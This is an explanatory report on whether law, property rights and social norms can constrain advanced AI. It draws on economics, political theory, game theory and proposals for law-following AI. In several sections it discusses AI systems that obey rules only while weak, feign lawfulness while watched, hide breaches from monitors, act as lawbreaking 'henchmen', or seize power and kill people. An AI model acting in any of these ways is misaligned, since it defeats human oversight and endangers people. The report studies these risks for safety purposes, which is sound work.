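# Can laws and social norms be relied on to keep constraining advanced AI?

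## What is being assumed, and how does it differ from expecting AI to be kind?

The persistence assumption is that existing laws and social norms will keep constraining AI and protecting people once AI is more powerful than people. Economists and technologists rely on it, often without saying so, when they forecast that people will live comfortably off their savings in an economy that machines run. Many researchers who study the dangers of AI think the assumption is naive. The dispute goes back at least to 2009, when the economist Robin Hanson argued that sharing a law with future robots matters more than sharing values with them. It intensified again around New Year 2026, over an essay about who would inherit the wealth of a fully automated economy.

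In this report, advanced AI means AI at or above human level across most tasks, and superintelligence means AI far above that level. Usage varies. *Superintelligence and Law*, an article forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, uses the term "superintelligence" for any AI agents that generally outperform people at cognitive and economic work. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or the public wanted. A legal order is a body of rules together with the courts, police and habits of compliance that make them effective. A social norm is an unwritten rule that people maintain by expecting one another to follow it and by approving or disapproving. An AI has goodwill if it cares about people for their own sake, regardless of what the rules say or what it gains.

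The persistence assumption appeals to people because it seems to make goodwill unnecessary. Banks usually return deposits because they would face consequences if they didn't, so customers don't have to rely on their goodwill. If AI could be constrained in the same way, people could live alongside a misaligned AI despite its strange goals, and the hard problem of giving machines the right values would matter much less.

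### Four conditions

For that to work, four things have to be true together:

1. Survival: a legal order outlasts the arrival of advanced AI.
2. Coverage: that legal order still protects people's lives and property.
3. Enforcement: someone, or some group of AIs, can and does enforce it on the strongest AIs.
4. Content: what it forbids includes the things that would ruin people.

A legal order that grew out of the present one would still count as having survived even if its statutes were different and AIs staffed it, including as judges. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will become subjects of law and use contracts and courts, and that the legal order will change greatly as a result.

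Even a thriving legal system might not protect humans, because it can deny legal standing to some of the creatures living under it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, point out in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* that humans did not respect the property rights of the dodo. The law must also bind the most powerful AI, since otherwise it would not protect people from that AI, just as a law that exempts the king does not protect people from him.

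The condition people most easily forget concerns the content of the rules. *On owning galaxies*, an essay from early 2026, supposes for the sake of argument that AIs will honour property rights, and observes that a far cleverer AI could still find a legally binding way to get people to sign their property away, without anyone breaking a rule.

How demanding these conditions are depends on the outcome one wants. For people to stay alive and fed, the law against killing would have to hold, along with some arrangement for giving them an income. For today's shareholders to keep their shares forever, whatever the shares come to be worth, much more would have to hold, and even a well-meaning government might end this by taxing them. Evidence that great fortunes would not last is therefore not necessarily evidence that people would starve, though people debating the question often conflate the two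 claims.

### A country to retire in

In a 2009 essay, Hanson describes asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. AI experts at a recent workshop had been happy to let robots be brilliant, but mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main thing, and he compared the question to choosing a new country after having to leave your own. You would want some people you liked, cheap goods, demand for your skills, and reasonable assurance that nobody would rob or kill you. You would not look for short, sickly inhabitants or choose by their answers to the World Values Survey.

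Hanson reasoned that while robots are roughly as capable as people, people should want from them what they want from immigrants, which is ability and enough respect for law to keep the peace. Robots' values would matter only in minor ways, such as how they vote or whether they crowd the hiking trails. Once robots are vastly more capable, people have little left to sell, so they are like someone choosing a country to retire in rather than one to work in. Retirees can live on their savings without being useful, as long as the locals respect those savings. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people could have a long and prosperous retirement, since even a modest income would buy a lot in such a rich economy.

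That "if" is the coverage condition. Hanson stated it openly but said less about enforcement. A retiree abroad usually has a government at home that would object to his murder, and neighbours who expect to grow old under the same rules that protect him. Without these, his safety depends on why the locals obey the law among themselves, and on whether their reason extends to a guest who contributes nothing.

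Hanson has since compared future AIs with future humans. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), people fear future AIs more because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and Hanson denies that they are. On that view, trusting the law to restrain AIs is no riskier than trusting it to restrain one's great-grandchildren, whose values nobody alive today can determine either.

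Katja Grace, a researcher who later became known for surveys of AI experts, replied to the 2009 essay that Hanson was right about only one kind of shared value. If two people each value their own pleasure, neither benefits from the other having the same taste. But the people worried about AI wanted an AI that values *our* pleasure. She thought this would in principle be far better for us than trade, just as you would gain far more from a world economy devoted to pleasing you than from trading with it.

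Grace still sided mostly with Hanson, for a reason he had not given. It is hard to tell what a cleverer mind values, since the same behaviour fits many different motives, and much easier to tell whether it has kept a simple rule. With a company, for example, an inspector can find out, with some trouble, whether it gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but it is practically impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks was close to the best one by some agreed set of values. Some company or government will also be the one to give an AI its values, and everyone else will have to take its word for what they are.

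Grace attached a condition that much of the later debate depends on. If the first advanced AI is so powerful that nobody but its programmer gets a say, then values are probably the thing to work on. If AI improves in steps, and no single system outmatches society for a long time, rules matter more. This variable is usually called takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff gives enforcement a chance to keep up because other parties are still strong enough at each stage to punish the strongest AI.

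### The premise out of sight

Hanson and Grace debated the persistence assumption openly, but it does more harm when a writer relies on it without stating it. The example that set off the 2026 exchange was *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025 by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They asked who would own the wealth in a world where machines could do all the work. They argued that the accumulation of capital has tended to limit itself until now, because a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As capital grows, its return falls and wages rise. Robots that can work without people would remove that limit. The share of income that goes to capital, historically between 20 and 40% in rich countries, would rise towards 100%, and approximately everything would end up with those who were richest at the transition, or with those among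 their heirs who saved most and invested for the long run. Even if everyone saved equally and earned the same return, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, where 1 means that one person gets everything, compared with a high of 0.63 recorded in any country so far.

All of this follows from the mechanics of saving, provided that a share issued in 2025 still gives its owner a claim on a robot factory in 2125. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the essay within the week in *Dos Capital*. He listed eight premises and marked four of them as implicit: that the world goes on supporting human life, that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they stay in control of their decisions and invest sensibly among minds that outmatch theirs, and that "private property claims are indefinitely respected at unlimited scale". He wrote that the conclusion is basic mathematics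 if all eight hold. The premises are the hard part to accept. He added that even perfect respect for property might not save human owners. The best investors will be AIs, so they will end up with nearly all capital if they are allowed to own it, and it is hard to see how an economy that AIs run would work if they cannot own anything.

Mowshowitz also quoted Yudkowsky, who complained that people were treating property rights as if they were laws of physics. Yudkowsky said one might as well write "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and wave it at the sea. This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that a title deed has force by itself. But Hanson argues that robots would respect the deed because they use the same law with each other, and Yudkowsky needs a further argument to show that they would not.

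Trammell and Patel said they were only exploring what follows from one model of inequality, but they did consider politics. They conceded that a ruling elite with a robotic army might have little need of popular support. They answered that power can come from being able to destroy as well as from being needed, and that advanced technology might spread the means of destruction widely enough to give ordinary people a continuing say. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that engineered diseases, their main example, threaten humans far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state has reason to shrink a population that has such a weapon.

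In February 2026 Kulveit made this a general criticism of how economists write about advanced AI. Most of their models take well-defined and well-protected property rights as given. Yet a property right is often, physically, a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row matters because the state has a monopoly on violence, can notice violations, and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. Communist and colonial regimes have shown how much property rights depend on that willingness. Economists who assume stable property are therefore also assuming something about who governs and who is armed, usually without discussing either. Kulveit objected to narrow models reaching the public as forecasts, without their caveats, though he accepted holding property fixed to study wages if the modeller says so.

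He gave the example of an analysis that takes the usual view on ten questions, any one of which could overturn its result. If the usual view has a 60% chance of being right on each, the analysis holds in 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, of possible worlds.

Multiplying ten 60% chances together gives a useful warning, but the result can be far off as an estimate because it is correct only if the ten assumptions are independent. The general method is to multiply the chance that the first assumption holds by the chance that each later one holds given that the earlier ones do. If the first has a 60% chance and each of the other nine has a 90% chance once the earlier ones are true, the total is 23%. If all ten are always true or false together, it is 60%. The assumptions behind a lawful future do seem to be linked. If some body, whether a state or a coalition of AIs, can still punish the strongest AI and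 wants to protect people, then property, human control of capital and tax collection are all more secure. The same applies to the four conditions set out above. At 60% each, the chance that all four hold is 13% if they are independent, and could be as high as 60% if they share a cause.

Correlation between the assumptions can also make the probability lower than 0.6%, as Kulveit noted. Some economists assume that human labour will keep its value through comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything is worth hiring because the better worker's time is scarce. They also assume that owners can copy AIs like any other capital, but then the AIs' time is not scarce, so each assumption makes the other less likely. The 0.6% is the chance that a particular analysis holds, not the chance that people do well. One of Mowshowitz's eight premises was that nobody would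 redistribute much wealth, and if that one fails, most people are better off.

### Law compared with goodwill

Even if the persistence assumption is false, people might still be safe because AI cares about them. Writers on both sides blur these two hopes, but they differ in almost every way, starting with what they depend on. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips) asks what makes a boundary binding, and finds only hard power and ethics in Yudkowsky's picture of the world. Law depends on power, because some party must be both able and willing to make violators lose more than they gain. Goodwill depends on ethics, which for an AI means whatever values its training gave it.

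Relying on law and relying on an AI's kindness can fail in different ways. Law stops constraining an AI when the AI no longer loses anything by breaking it, which can happen even if its goals never change. An AI might keep every contract for years while it is weak, then stop once it is stronger. Real goodwill would not fade as the AI grew stronger, but the AI might never have had it, or might care about something associated with people, such as their expressions of approval, rather than the people themselves.

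The evidence for relying on law also comes from different places than the evidence for relying on goodwill. Evidence about law comes from history and economics, and there is plenty of it, but all of it is about humans. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, cites the Nordic social democrats, who began as Marxists committed to abolishing private property and now preside over some of the most secure property in the world. This gives some support to the idea that owners can be safe without the affection of those in power. But the Nordic parties gave up the aim before they won office, so their example doesn't show whether the law would have stopped them. Evidence about goodwill has to come from AI systems themselves, from how they behave and what researchers can read of their inner workings. Grace's point about checking favours law here, though less than it first seems to, because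 obedience or kindness from an AI that could not get away with disobedience is little evidence of how an AI that could would behave.

People who want to strengthen legal constraints on AI would spread power among many AIs and institutions, slow the takeoff, and close the loopholes that would ruin people. They might also hope that AIs will respect human property for fear that their own would be taken next, a motive that needs no kindness. Making AIs more benevolent would instead involve work on training and on tests that an AI cannot fake. The two programmes compete for money and attention but seldom hinder each other.

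Relying on law also requires less of an AI than expecting it to be kind, which is a large part of its attraction. Carlsmith imagines a sect of honest, peaceful, law-abiding humans who spend all their spare money on paperclips. A liberal society would have no grounds to object to them. If the sect legally grew more powerful than everyone else combined, most of the future's resources would go into paperclips, while other people lived safely on ample plots of their own. Carlsmith calls this a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their things. For someone who mainly wants to go on living, it may be good enough. To reach this outcome, though, he has to stipulate that the sect will keep respecting the law after it no longer has to, which is the persistence assumption.

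### How little caring would be enough?

AIs might not need much goodwill to spare people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in 2025, considers a case where law has already failed and misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. Unless something motivated the AIs to spare them, people would then die as a by-product of industrial growth, perhaps because the AIs boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart for materials. Sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month and lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even a billionth as much as about everything else might therefore spare them.

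Human behaviour gives some reason to think AIs might care enough to keep people alive. People give up a little for animals that are too weak to bargain with them, even though evolution was not trying to make people kind. Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85%, and the chance that a small motive would fall short at about 20%, which leaves a roughly 70% chance that they have a sufficient motive. However, the 85% includes AIs that spare people because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of caring that arises from training at 1%. Such a large disagreement between careful people suggests that neither number is based on much evidence.

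Slight caring would not stop AIs from killing people while seizing power, if killing helped. It also might not last in a race where any AI that paused for people's sake fell behind. Redwood Research's overall guess is that, if AIs took over, about half of the people then living would die, with a one in four chance of extinction. The survivors might be living in a shelter on a wrecked planet. Even if slight caring saved lives, it would not protect anyone's shares.

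### An AI that values the law

An AI that obeys the law because it values the law is a mixed case between law and goodwill. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a research programme for building such an AI, called legal alignment. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a similar future in a reply to *On owning galaxies*. He wrote that if AI is misaligned, obviously nobody gets anything. But if developers succeed in their current attempt to make AI follow a written specification, that document would contain the sort of instructions one gives a good remote worker: serve the users, do not break national law, and defer to a board that can amend these instructions. Alexander doubted that there would be much time to replace this approach between AI that can work like a good remote worker and superintelligence. Future governments and markets could then develop from the present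 ones, and money might keep its value.

In this scenario, the AI obeys the law because of its training, not because a court restrains it. Kindness would also come from training, so the two may not be separate lines of defence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates why shared weaknesses matter. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. But if they always fail on the same occasions, they protect no better than one. The paper then compares seven techniques for aligning AI and tentatively finds that they share many weaknesses. Lawfulness and kindness that come from the same training process could share weaknesses too. Whatever leads an AI to feign lawfulness while its overseers are watching could also lead it to feign kindness.

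Expecting AI to obey the law only partly overlaps with expecting it to be kind. Because laws are written down and kindness is not, training might instil respect for the law but not kindness. The reverse could also happen. If a legislature followed proper procedure to remove people's protections, a kind AI would balk, while an AI that valued only the law would carry out the new statute. The law-abiding AI's good character therefore does not improve the law's coverage or content. Nor does an AI enforce the law against other AIs just by obeying it. *On owning galaxies* notes that OpenAI, in its published specification, told its models not to act as enforcers of laws or morality.

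Law can serve as a backup when training fails only if even a misaligned AI obeys it because the penalty for breaking it is too high. Other AIs would probably have to impose that penalty. If they came out of the same training as the AI they are policing, a flaw in that training could both misalign that AI and stop the others from enforcing the law.

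## What keeps laws and norms in force among people?

Among people, as among AIs, a penalty works only if someone is willing to impose it. A constitution can forbid a president from jailing his critics, but if soldiers, judges and taxpayers go along with him, the critics stay in jail. Usually no court has the power to force a national government to obey. Yet many governments obey their own laws most of the time, even when breaking them would be convenient.

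Political economists usually say that laws and norms stay in force because they are self-enforcing, meaning that each powerful party is better off keeping them than breaking them. That depends on how everyone else would respond to a breach, so most of the theory is about getting people to respond together.

### How citizens check a ruler

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats respect for rights as a coordination problem among citizens. It describes a ruler facing two groups, neither strong enough to overthrow him alone. If both would rebel whenever he robbed either of them, he would leave both in peace to avoid losing his throne. But the group he has not robbed must take a risk for the other's sake, and he can discourage it from doing so by offering it some of the loot. Weingast thought citizens would find it hard to overcome such differences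 of interest without some central device to help them.

People can therefore be much stronger together than their ruler and still get nothing. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) models a ruler who divides a fixed sum among the citizens each period and keeps the rest. Protesters suffer for protesting, and the ruler falls only if enough people protest at once. In one stable outcome, the ruler keeps everything and nobody protests, because a lone protester would suffer and change nothing. Fearon shows that without elections, every stable outcome is like this if citizens can see only how the ruler has treated them personally and small protests go unnoticed. Citizens need a signal that everyone sees, and elections on fixed dates provide one, because everyone notices at once when a ruler cancels an election or refuses to leave after losing.

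The election date is a focal point, an arrangement that parties settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station, for example, might both go to the big clock because each expects the other to go there. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea, and Myerson uses it in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* to explain the foundations of political institutions. On this account, a written constitution is useful largely because it tells everyone which acts to treat as a breach, so it has to be clear and public. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* draws two further conditions from the literature on self-enforcing constitutions: both rulers and citizens must gain from the bargain, and it must serve citizens broadly.

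Rulers also need officials to carry out their orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that officials are reluctant to carry out illegal orders when they fear later punishment, and that each official's choice depends on what he expects other officials to do. Well-known human rights laws can help officials refuse together. But officials can also coordinate to break the constitution. Apolte (2022), in *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders*, finds that popular support, widespread corruption and poor separation of powers make it easier for a government to get public authorities to do this. A ruler who could use machines to do officials' work would not need to persuade officials.

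Even perfect coordination cannot make up for a large enough difference in strength. Fearon works through an argument by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, in which two parties can either compete for a prize in elections or try to seize it permanently by force, which destroys part of it. Each party accepts elections if its chance of winning them is at least its chance of winning a fight multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive. If one party, the rich, would win 90% of fights and a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, they will accept elections only if they expect to win at least 72% of them. If they would win 99% of fights and destroy only 2% of the prize, that threshold rises to about 97%.

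Fearon objects that this doesn't explain why anyone bothers with elections, since the parties could toss a coin or divide the spoils. But a division of the spoils would also have to leave each party better off than fighting would. A party that can win by force with little loss will keep only those rules that give it nearly everything, unless something besides self-interest holds it back. The problem is harder if its strength is growing, because it may want to renegotiate a bargain that suited it when it was weaker.

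### Enforcement without a government

Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that most social scientists skip the hard part by assuming a government that can enforce its rules. In their account, ordinary people can enforce law by each refusing to deal with those who break it, as long as some institution tells them what counts as a breach.

One model has two buyers and a seller who sometimes has a chance to save money by cheating one of them. Cheating loses him money only if both buyers then boycott him. But they may disagree about what counts as cheating, and a boycott costs the second buyer money even though the seller cheated only the first. A court with no power to punish anyone can remove the disagreement by announcing a verdict. The second buyer then joins the boycott to keep her own protection. If she stayed out, she would reveal that she no longer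 finds the system worth supporting, so the first buyer would stop boycotting on her behalf and the seller would know he could profit by cheating her.

She will make that sacrifice only if the court's verdicts match her own idea of a wrong often enough and she expects the other buyer to join in. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that a law that depends on this kind of enforcement must be clear, stable and open, and must address the interests of everyone who enforces it.

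A law need not address the interests of people who aren't needed to enforce it. If two rich buyers can deter the seller by themselves, their law can ignore what he does to a peasant. This is the coverage condition again, and it is a serious problem for people who might one day contribute nothing to enforcement. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. A constitution can therefore be nearly stable while leaving a large part of the population enslaved.

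### Why the owner usually wins

Some respect for ownership can arise without courts or reasoning. In the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists use to study fights between animals, two animals want the same territory. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove leaves if the other animal fights. If the territory is worth 4 and an injury is worth −10, two Hawks with equal chances of winning average (4 − 10)/2, or −3, each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves average 2 each.

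In *Asymmetric games*, Maynard Smith (1982) added a strategy called Bourgeois, which plays Hawk as the owner and Dove as the intruder. Once everyone plays it, nobody gains by switching. An intruder that fights averages −3 instead of the 0 it would get by leaving, and an owner that won't fight averages 2 instead of 4. The result holds whenever the harm from injury exceeds the value of the territory, even if owners are no stronger than intruders and value the territory no more.

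The opposite rule, that owners give way to intruders, is stable under the same condition. *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, a set of lecture notes from 2011, gives the example of a social spider that follows this rule, though it is rare in nature. More commonly, the bigger animal wins. When funnel-web spiders contest a web, they vibrate it, which reveals their weights, and the lighter one retreats (Maynard Smith, 1989, *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*). Researchers could turn a likely loser into a winner by gluing a small lead weight to its back. So even creatures that want to avoid a fight could settle on giving way to the strongest rather than to the owner, and that would be bad for people dealing with AIs.

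Respect for owners also breaks down when it creates permanent losers. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that how much a defeat harms an animal depends on what it would have had if it had walked away. If only territory holders breed, and vacant territories almost never appear, an animal that always respects owners will have no offspring. It loses almost nothing by risking death, so it fights. Grafen called this the desperado effect. Age is a safer basis for a convention than size, because young animals can expect to be old one day, while the smallest adult will always be the smallest. Grafen concluded that ownership can settle minor disputes but not those on which an animal's whole future depends. AIs that could never own anything would likewise have almost nothing to lose by not respecting owners.

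Human societies have also enforced rules quite unlike modern property law. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described hunter-gatherers as practising "socially enforced altruism", in which a hunter was all but obliged to give his kill to the group. According to *The case for AI property rights*, groups enforced this through ridicule and ostracism, and occasionally by ambushing and murdering a skilled hunter who was too stingy. Hunter-gatherer cultures differ in how far they recognise property, but those that live much like early humans all tolerate less inequality than large modern societies do.

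Assadi uses this to argue that secure property comes more from the logic of coordination than from human nature, so AIs without human instincts could have it too. That seems right, but coordination doesn't always protect owners. The hunters' neighbours coordinated on taking the meat. People who live off their investments among more productive AIs need a rule that protects their property, and the theory of coordination doesn't guarantee that this rule will prevail.

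### When keeping the rules pays

A simple calculation, standard in the theory of repeated games, shows what compliance depends on. Suppose a party receives c in every period while it keeps the rules, and breaking them brings a one-off gain of g. Others catch and punish the offender with probability q, in which case it receives only e in every later period. Otherwise it continues to receive c. The weight the party gives to the next period compared with this one is δ, which is between 0 and 1.

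Punishment costs the offender c − e per period. A loss of 1 in every future period, starting with the next, is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying this by the loss per period and by the chance of punishment gives the expected cost of a breach. Compliance pays when the gain is no larger:

g ≤ δq(c − e)/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.95, c = 10, e = 2 and q = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.95 × 0.5 × 8/0.05, or 76. The party will pass up any gain smaller than 76, which is more than seven periods' income. Now suppose it needs others less and would still receive 9 per period after they stopped dealing with it (e = 9). The threshold falls to 9.5. If its chance of getting caught also falls to 0.1, the threshold is 1.9, and a gain worth a fifth of one period's income is enough to tempt it, even though its goals haven't changed.

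| Situation (c = 10 throughout) | δ | q | e | Threshold for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends heavily on others | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2 | 76 |
| Needs others less | 0.95 | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Needs others less and is hard to catch | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Needs others less but is closely watched | 0.95 | 0.9 | 9 | 17.1 |
| Needs others less, is closely watched and is more patient | 0.99 | 0.9 | 9 | 89.1 |

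The last two rows show that good monitoring and a long horizon can more than make up for greater independence, at least with these invented numbers. But if independence is complete (e equals c), the party loses nothing by being cut off, so the threshold is zero however patient it is and however well others watch it. Grafen's desperado is in the same position for the opposite reason, since it gets almost nothing whether or not it is cut off.

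### How advanced AI would change the terms

Advanced AI would probably raise e. A burglar needs shops, doctors and electricity that other people supply, whereas an AI with its own robots and power stations could do without people. Copies hidden on many computers would also make it harder to punish. Other AIs could lower e, because an AI that doesn't need people may still need chips from a factory that another AI runs, or may fear an attack by AIs as strong as itself. If the other AIs could leave it with nothing, e would be 0, and with δ = 0.95 and q = 0.9 the threshold would be 171. Their power to punish helps people only if they would use it against an AI that commits a crime against people.

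The income from compliance, c, would rise if law-abiding AIs could earn wages, own property and trade on good terms. It would fall if people had little to sell them, or if obeying the law meant accepting shutdown. Compliance depends on the gap between c and e. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* finds, in a model of two traders, that repeated dealing can keep them honest, but under stricter conditions as they become more unequal in size. Beyond some level of inequality, only an institution with the power to punish can keep them honest.

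Advanced AI could raise or lower q, the chance of punishment. An AI that understands its overseers' monitoring better than they do can hide a breach, or commit one that no human would recognise. But AIs can also watch other AIs around the clock and read records far too long for human inspectors, and developers can examine an AI's internal workings in ways that no police force can examine a suspect's brain. In this formula, though, q is zero if nobody is willing to punish breaches, even if monitors detect every one.

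More capable AIs could also take more in a single breach, which raises the gain, g. Some breaches would be much worse than ordinary theft because they would disable the people or AIs who might punish them. An AI that seized control of the police would get the gain, avoid punishment even if detected, and keep its income, so by this calculation it would have no reason for restraint. This is the main reason a sudden jump in one system's power is so dangerous. On the other hand, people might own only a tiny part of a vast machine economy, in which case robbing them would bring little.

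Patience usually favors compliance. An AI has more future income to protect than a person does if it expects to run for centuries or cares about what happens then, and less if it expects its developer to replace it in a few months. With δ = 0.5 and the other numbers as in the table's first row, the threshold is only 4.

But a patient AI also values lasting gains more. Suppose a breach brings b in every period forever, even if others catch the offender, as seizing land might. The gain is then worth b/(1 − δ), and the condition reduces to b ≤ δq(c − e). With the original numbers, b can be at most 3.8, and increasing δ from 0.95 to 0.99 raises this limit only to 3.96. Patience therefore does little to deter permanent conquest, though it deters petty fraud well.

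### Habit, legitimacy and acceptance

The calculation leaves out many of the reasons people obey. Most people refrain from robbing their neighbours out of habit, without working out whether they would gain from it, and many would refuse even if they were certain to get away with it. The psychologist Tom Tyler, whose work Hadfield and Weingast review, found that people are more likely to comply with rules they believe treat them fairly. Experiments in many cultures have also found that people will pay to punish bad behaviour even when they get nothing material in return. A society of such people can maintain laws that would collapse if everyone were purely selfish.

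Scholars disagree about how far these motives can be relied on. Fearon accepts that democracy might survive because rulers have come to believe in its rules, but notes that liberal theorists since Locke have not wanted to depend on leaders being virtuous. Power is tempting, and a faction in a bitter contest can persuade itself that it has a duty to keep the other side out of office. Hadfield and Weingast add that anyone who assumes people prefer to obey still has to explain where that preference came from.

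The omission matters for AI because the historical record of law comes from people, who respond to incentives but also act from conscience and habit. If conscience and habit accounted for much of their compliance, the record makes incentives look stronger than they are, and an AI that responded only to incentives would break rules that people in its position would have kept. An AI might instead acquire something like a conscience from its training. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished people who accept the law as a standard for their own conduct from those who merely predict its penalties, and an AI that accepted the law in this way could comply even well below the threshold in the table.

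### How norms differ from law

Social norms also depend on other people's reactions, but they are enforced by neighbours, colleagues and customers, who may shun an offender or gossip about him. A well-known study by Robert Ellickson found that ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled their disputes this way without help from the law. Courts and police can pursue someone who doesn't mind being disliked, but norms have much less influence on such a person. They would also have little influence on an AI that neither wanted approval nor needed a good reputation for its business.

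Law, as Hadfield and Weingast define it, can be enforced by the same private people who enforce norms. It counts as law because an identifiable institution can state the rules and deliberately change them, as when a parliament changes a tax from midnight. Nobody has that authority over a custom such as queuing, so norms tend to change slowly. However, a norm that people follow only because they think everyone else supports it can collapse quickly once they learn otherwise.

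AI could make norms change much faster. A developer that retrained a widely used model could change the social behavior of millions of copies in a day, without debate or a vote. And if AIs came to do most of the buying, selling and hiring, business norms would depend mainly on what behavior AIs tolerated from each other.

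## Do present AI systems keep to laws and norms, and can they be built to?

The calculation in the last section describes an agent that keeps a rule only when it would lose more than it gains by breaking it. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wants to know what the law is to look at it as a person like this would, a "bad man" who cares only about the consequences it lets him predict. He keeps a contract only if a court would make him pay for breaking it. The alternative is to accept the law as a standard for one's own conduct, which Hart called the internal point of view. Someone can take this view without thinking the law is morally right. He stops at a red light on an empty road at night, and thinks a driver who goes through it has done something wrong as well as risky.

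O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, apply this distinction to AI agents, defined as systems that can do anything at a computer as well as a human expert. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it is loyal to its user but treats the law as the bad man does. A henchman would avoid crimes that might bring its user a fine or a scandal, so it would usually look law-abiding. But it would break the law whenever it expected its user to gain overall, and it might hide the breach even from the user, who could then honestly deny knowing about it. Some people may well want to buy such an agent.

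When penalties are heavy, a henchman and an AI that accepts the law behave much the same. In the table above, the threshold fell from 76 to 1.9 as a party became less dependent and harder to catch. A henchman offered a gain of 50 would refuse it before that change and take it afterwards, while an AI with Hart's attitude would refuse it both times. So if nobody can punish the strongest AI, the persistence assumption depends on that AI having something like Hart's attitude.

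Governments might run into this problem well before superintelligence. A human official who abuses a prisoner risks prosecution, whereas an AI henchman in the same job would be deterred only by the risk to its boss. That risk is small if the boss is a president who controls the prosecutors. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and that AI henchmen would remove that need.

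### What the AI would obey

O'Keefe and colleagues propose an agent that serves its user loyally but refuses to break the law on the user's behalf. Earlier scholars imagined translating statutes into computer code, which works badly for rules such as "take reasonable care". Language models can read the rules as written, look up changes, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues would not require agents to obey every law perfectly. They care most about the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and are open to letting an agent take some legal risks, as businesses do. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest where AI exercises government power, and are unsure how far to extend it.

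One difficulty is that existing law imposes duties on people. O'Keefe and colleagues would change this by making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent for this status in Spanish law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* instead describes building AI that behaves as if it were a human bound by the law. Such an AI would not make fraudulent claims when marketing a product, even if no fraud statute applied to it. Recent laws in California and New York already use this comparison when they refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

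Someone must also decide whose law the AI should follow. Suppose a user in Germany gives a task to an agent running on a server in Ireland, the agent's developer is in California, and the task could harm someone in Brazil. The law of any of these places could reasonably apply, and scholars have not settled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them. Who chooses matters a good deal for safety, because users allowed to choose could pick the country with the weakest protections.

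An AI can follow the letter of the law or its purpose. Suppose a statute forbids selling a drug without a doctor's prescription, and an AI agent hires one doctor to sign ten thousand prescriptions a day. If the agent followed only the letter of the statute, it might see nothing wrong with this. Following the purpose would lead it to stop, but it would have to judge what the statute is for, and people would have to trust its judgement. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* mentions several methods that courts use to limit this discretion, such as reasoning from decided cases and standard rules for reading statutes. It also considers interpreting laws in light of principles like justice and fairness, but says that AI systems cannot yet do this well, though they may learn to.

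O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate guide for AI than ethics chosen by developers. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and refused to draw a white couple although it would draw couples of other races. Many people concluded that Google's employees were imposing their politics on everyone else. In a democracy, people who disagree about values at least have an agreed way of making law. But law permits a lot of cruelty, and sometimes requires it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* therefore presents obedience to law as a minimum standard of conduct, which other methods have to supplement.

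### How training might produce obedience

An AI will not obey the law just because its developer or user is decent. O'Keefe and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably do what a well-meaning person intends, including when that person wants it to obey the law. If someone solved that problem, people with bad intentions would also get AIs that did what they wanted, even when it was illegal, so making AI follow the law requires separate work.

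The obvious way to build AI systems that follow the law is to adapt how developers already train them. Developers write down how a model should behave, have people or other AIs grade its outputs against that document, and adjust the model so that outputs with high grades become more likely. Some models also consult the document before they answer. A developer could do the same with legal rules. The existing method has had mixed results so far, and models trained this way still produce falsehoods, leak private information and help with hacking.

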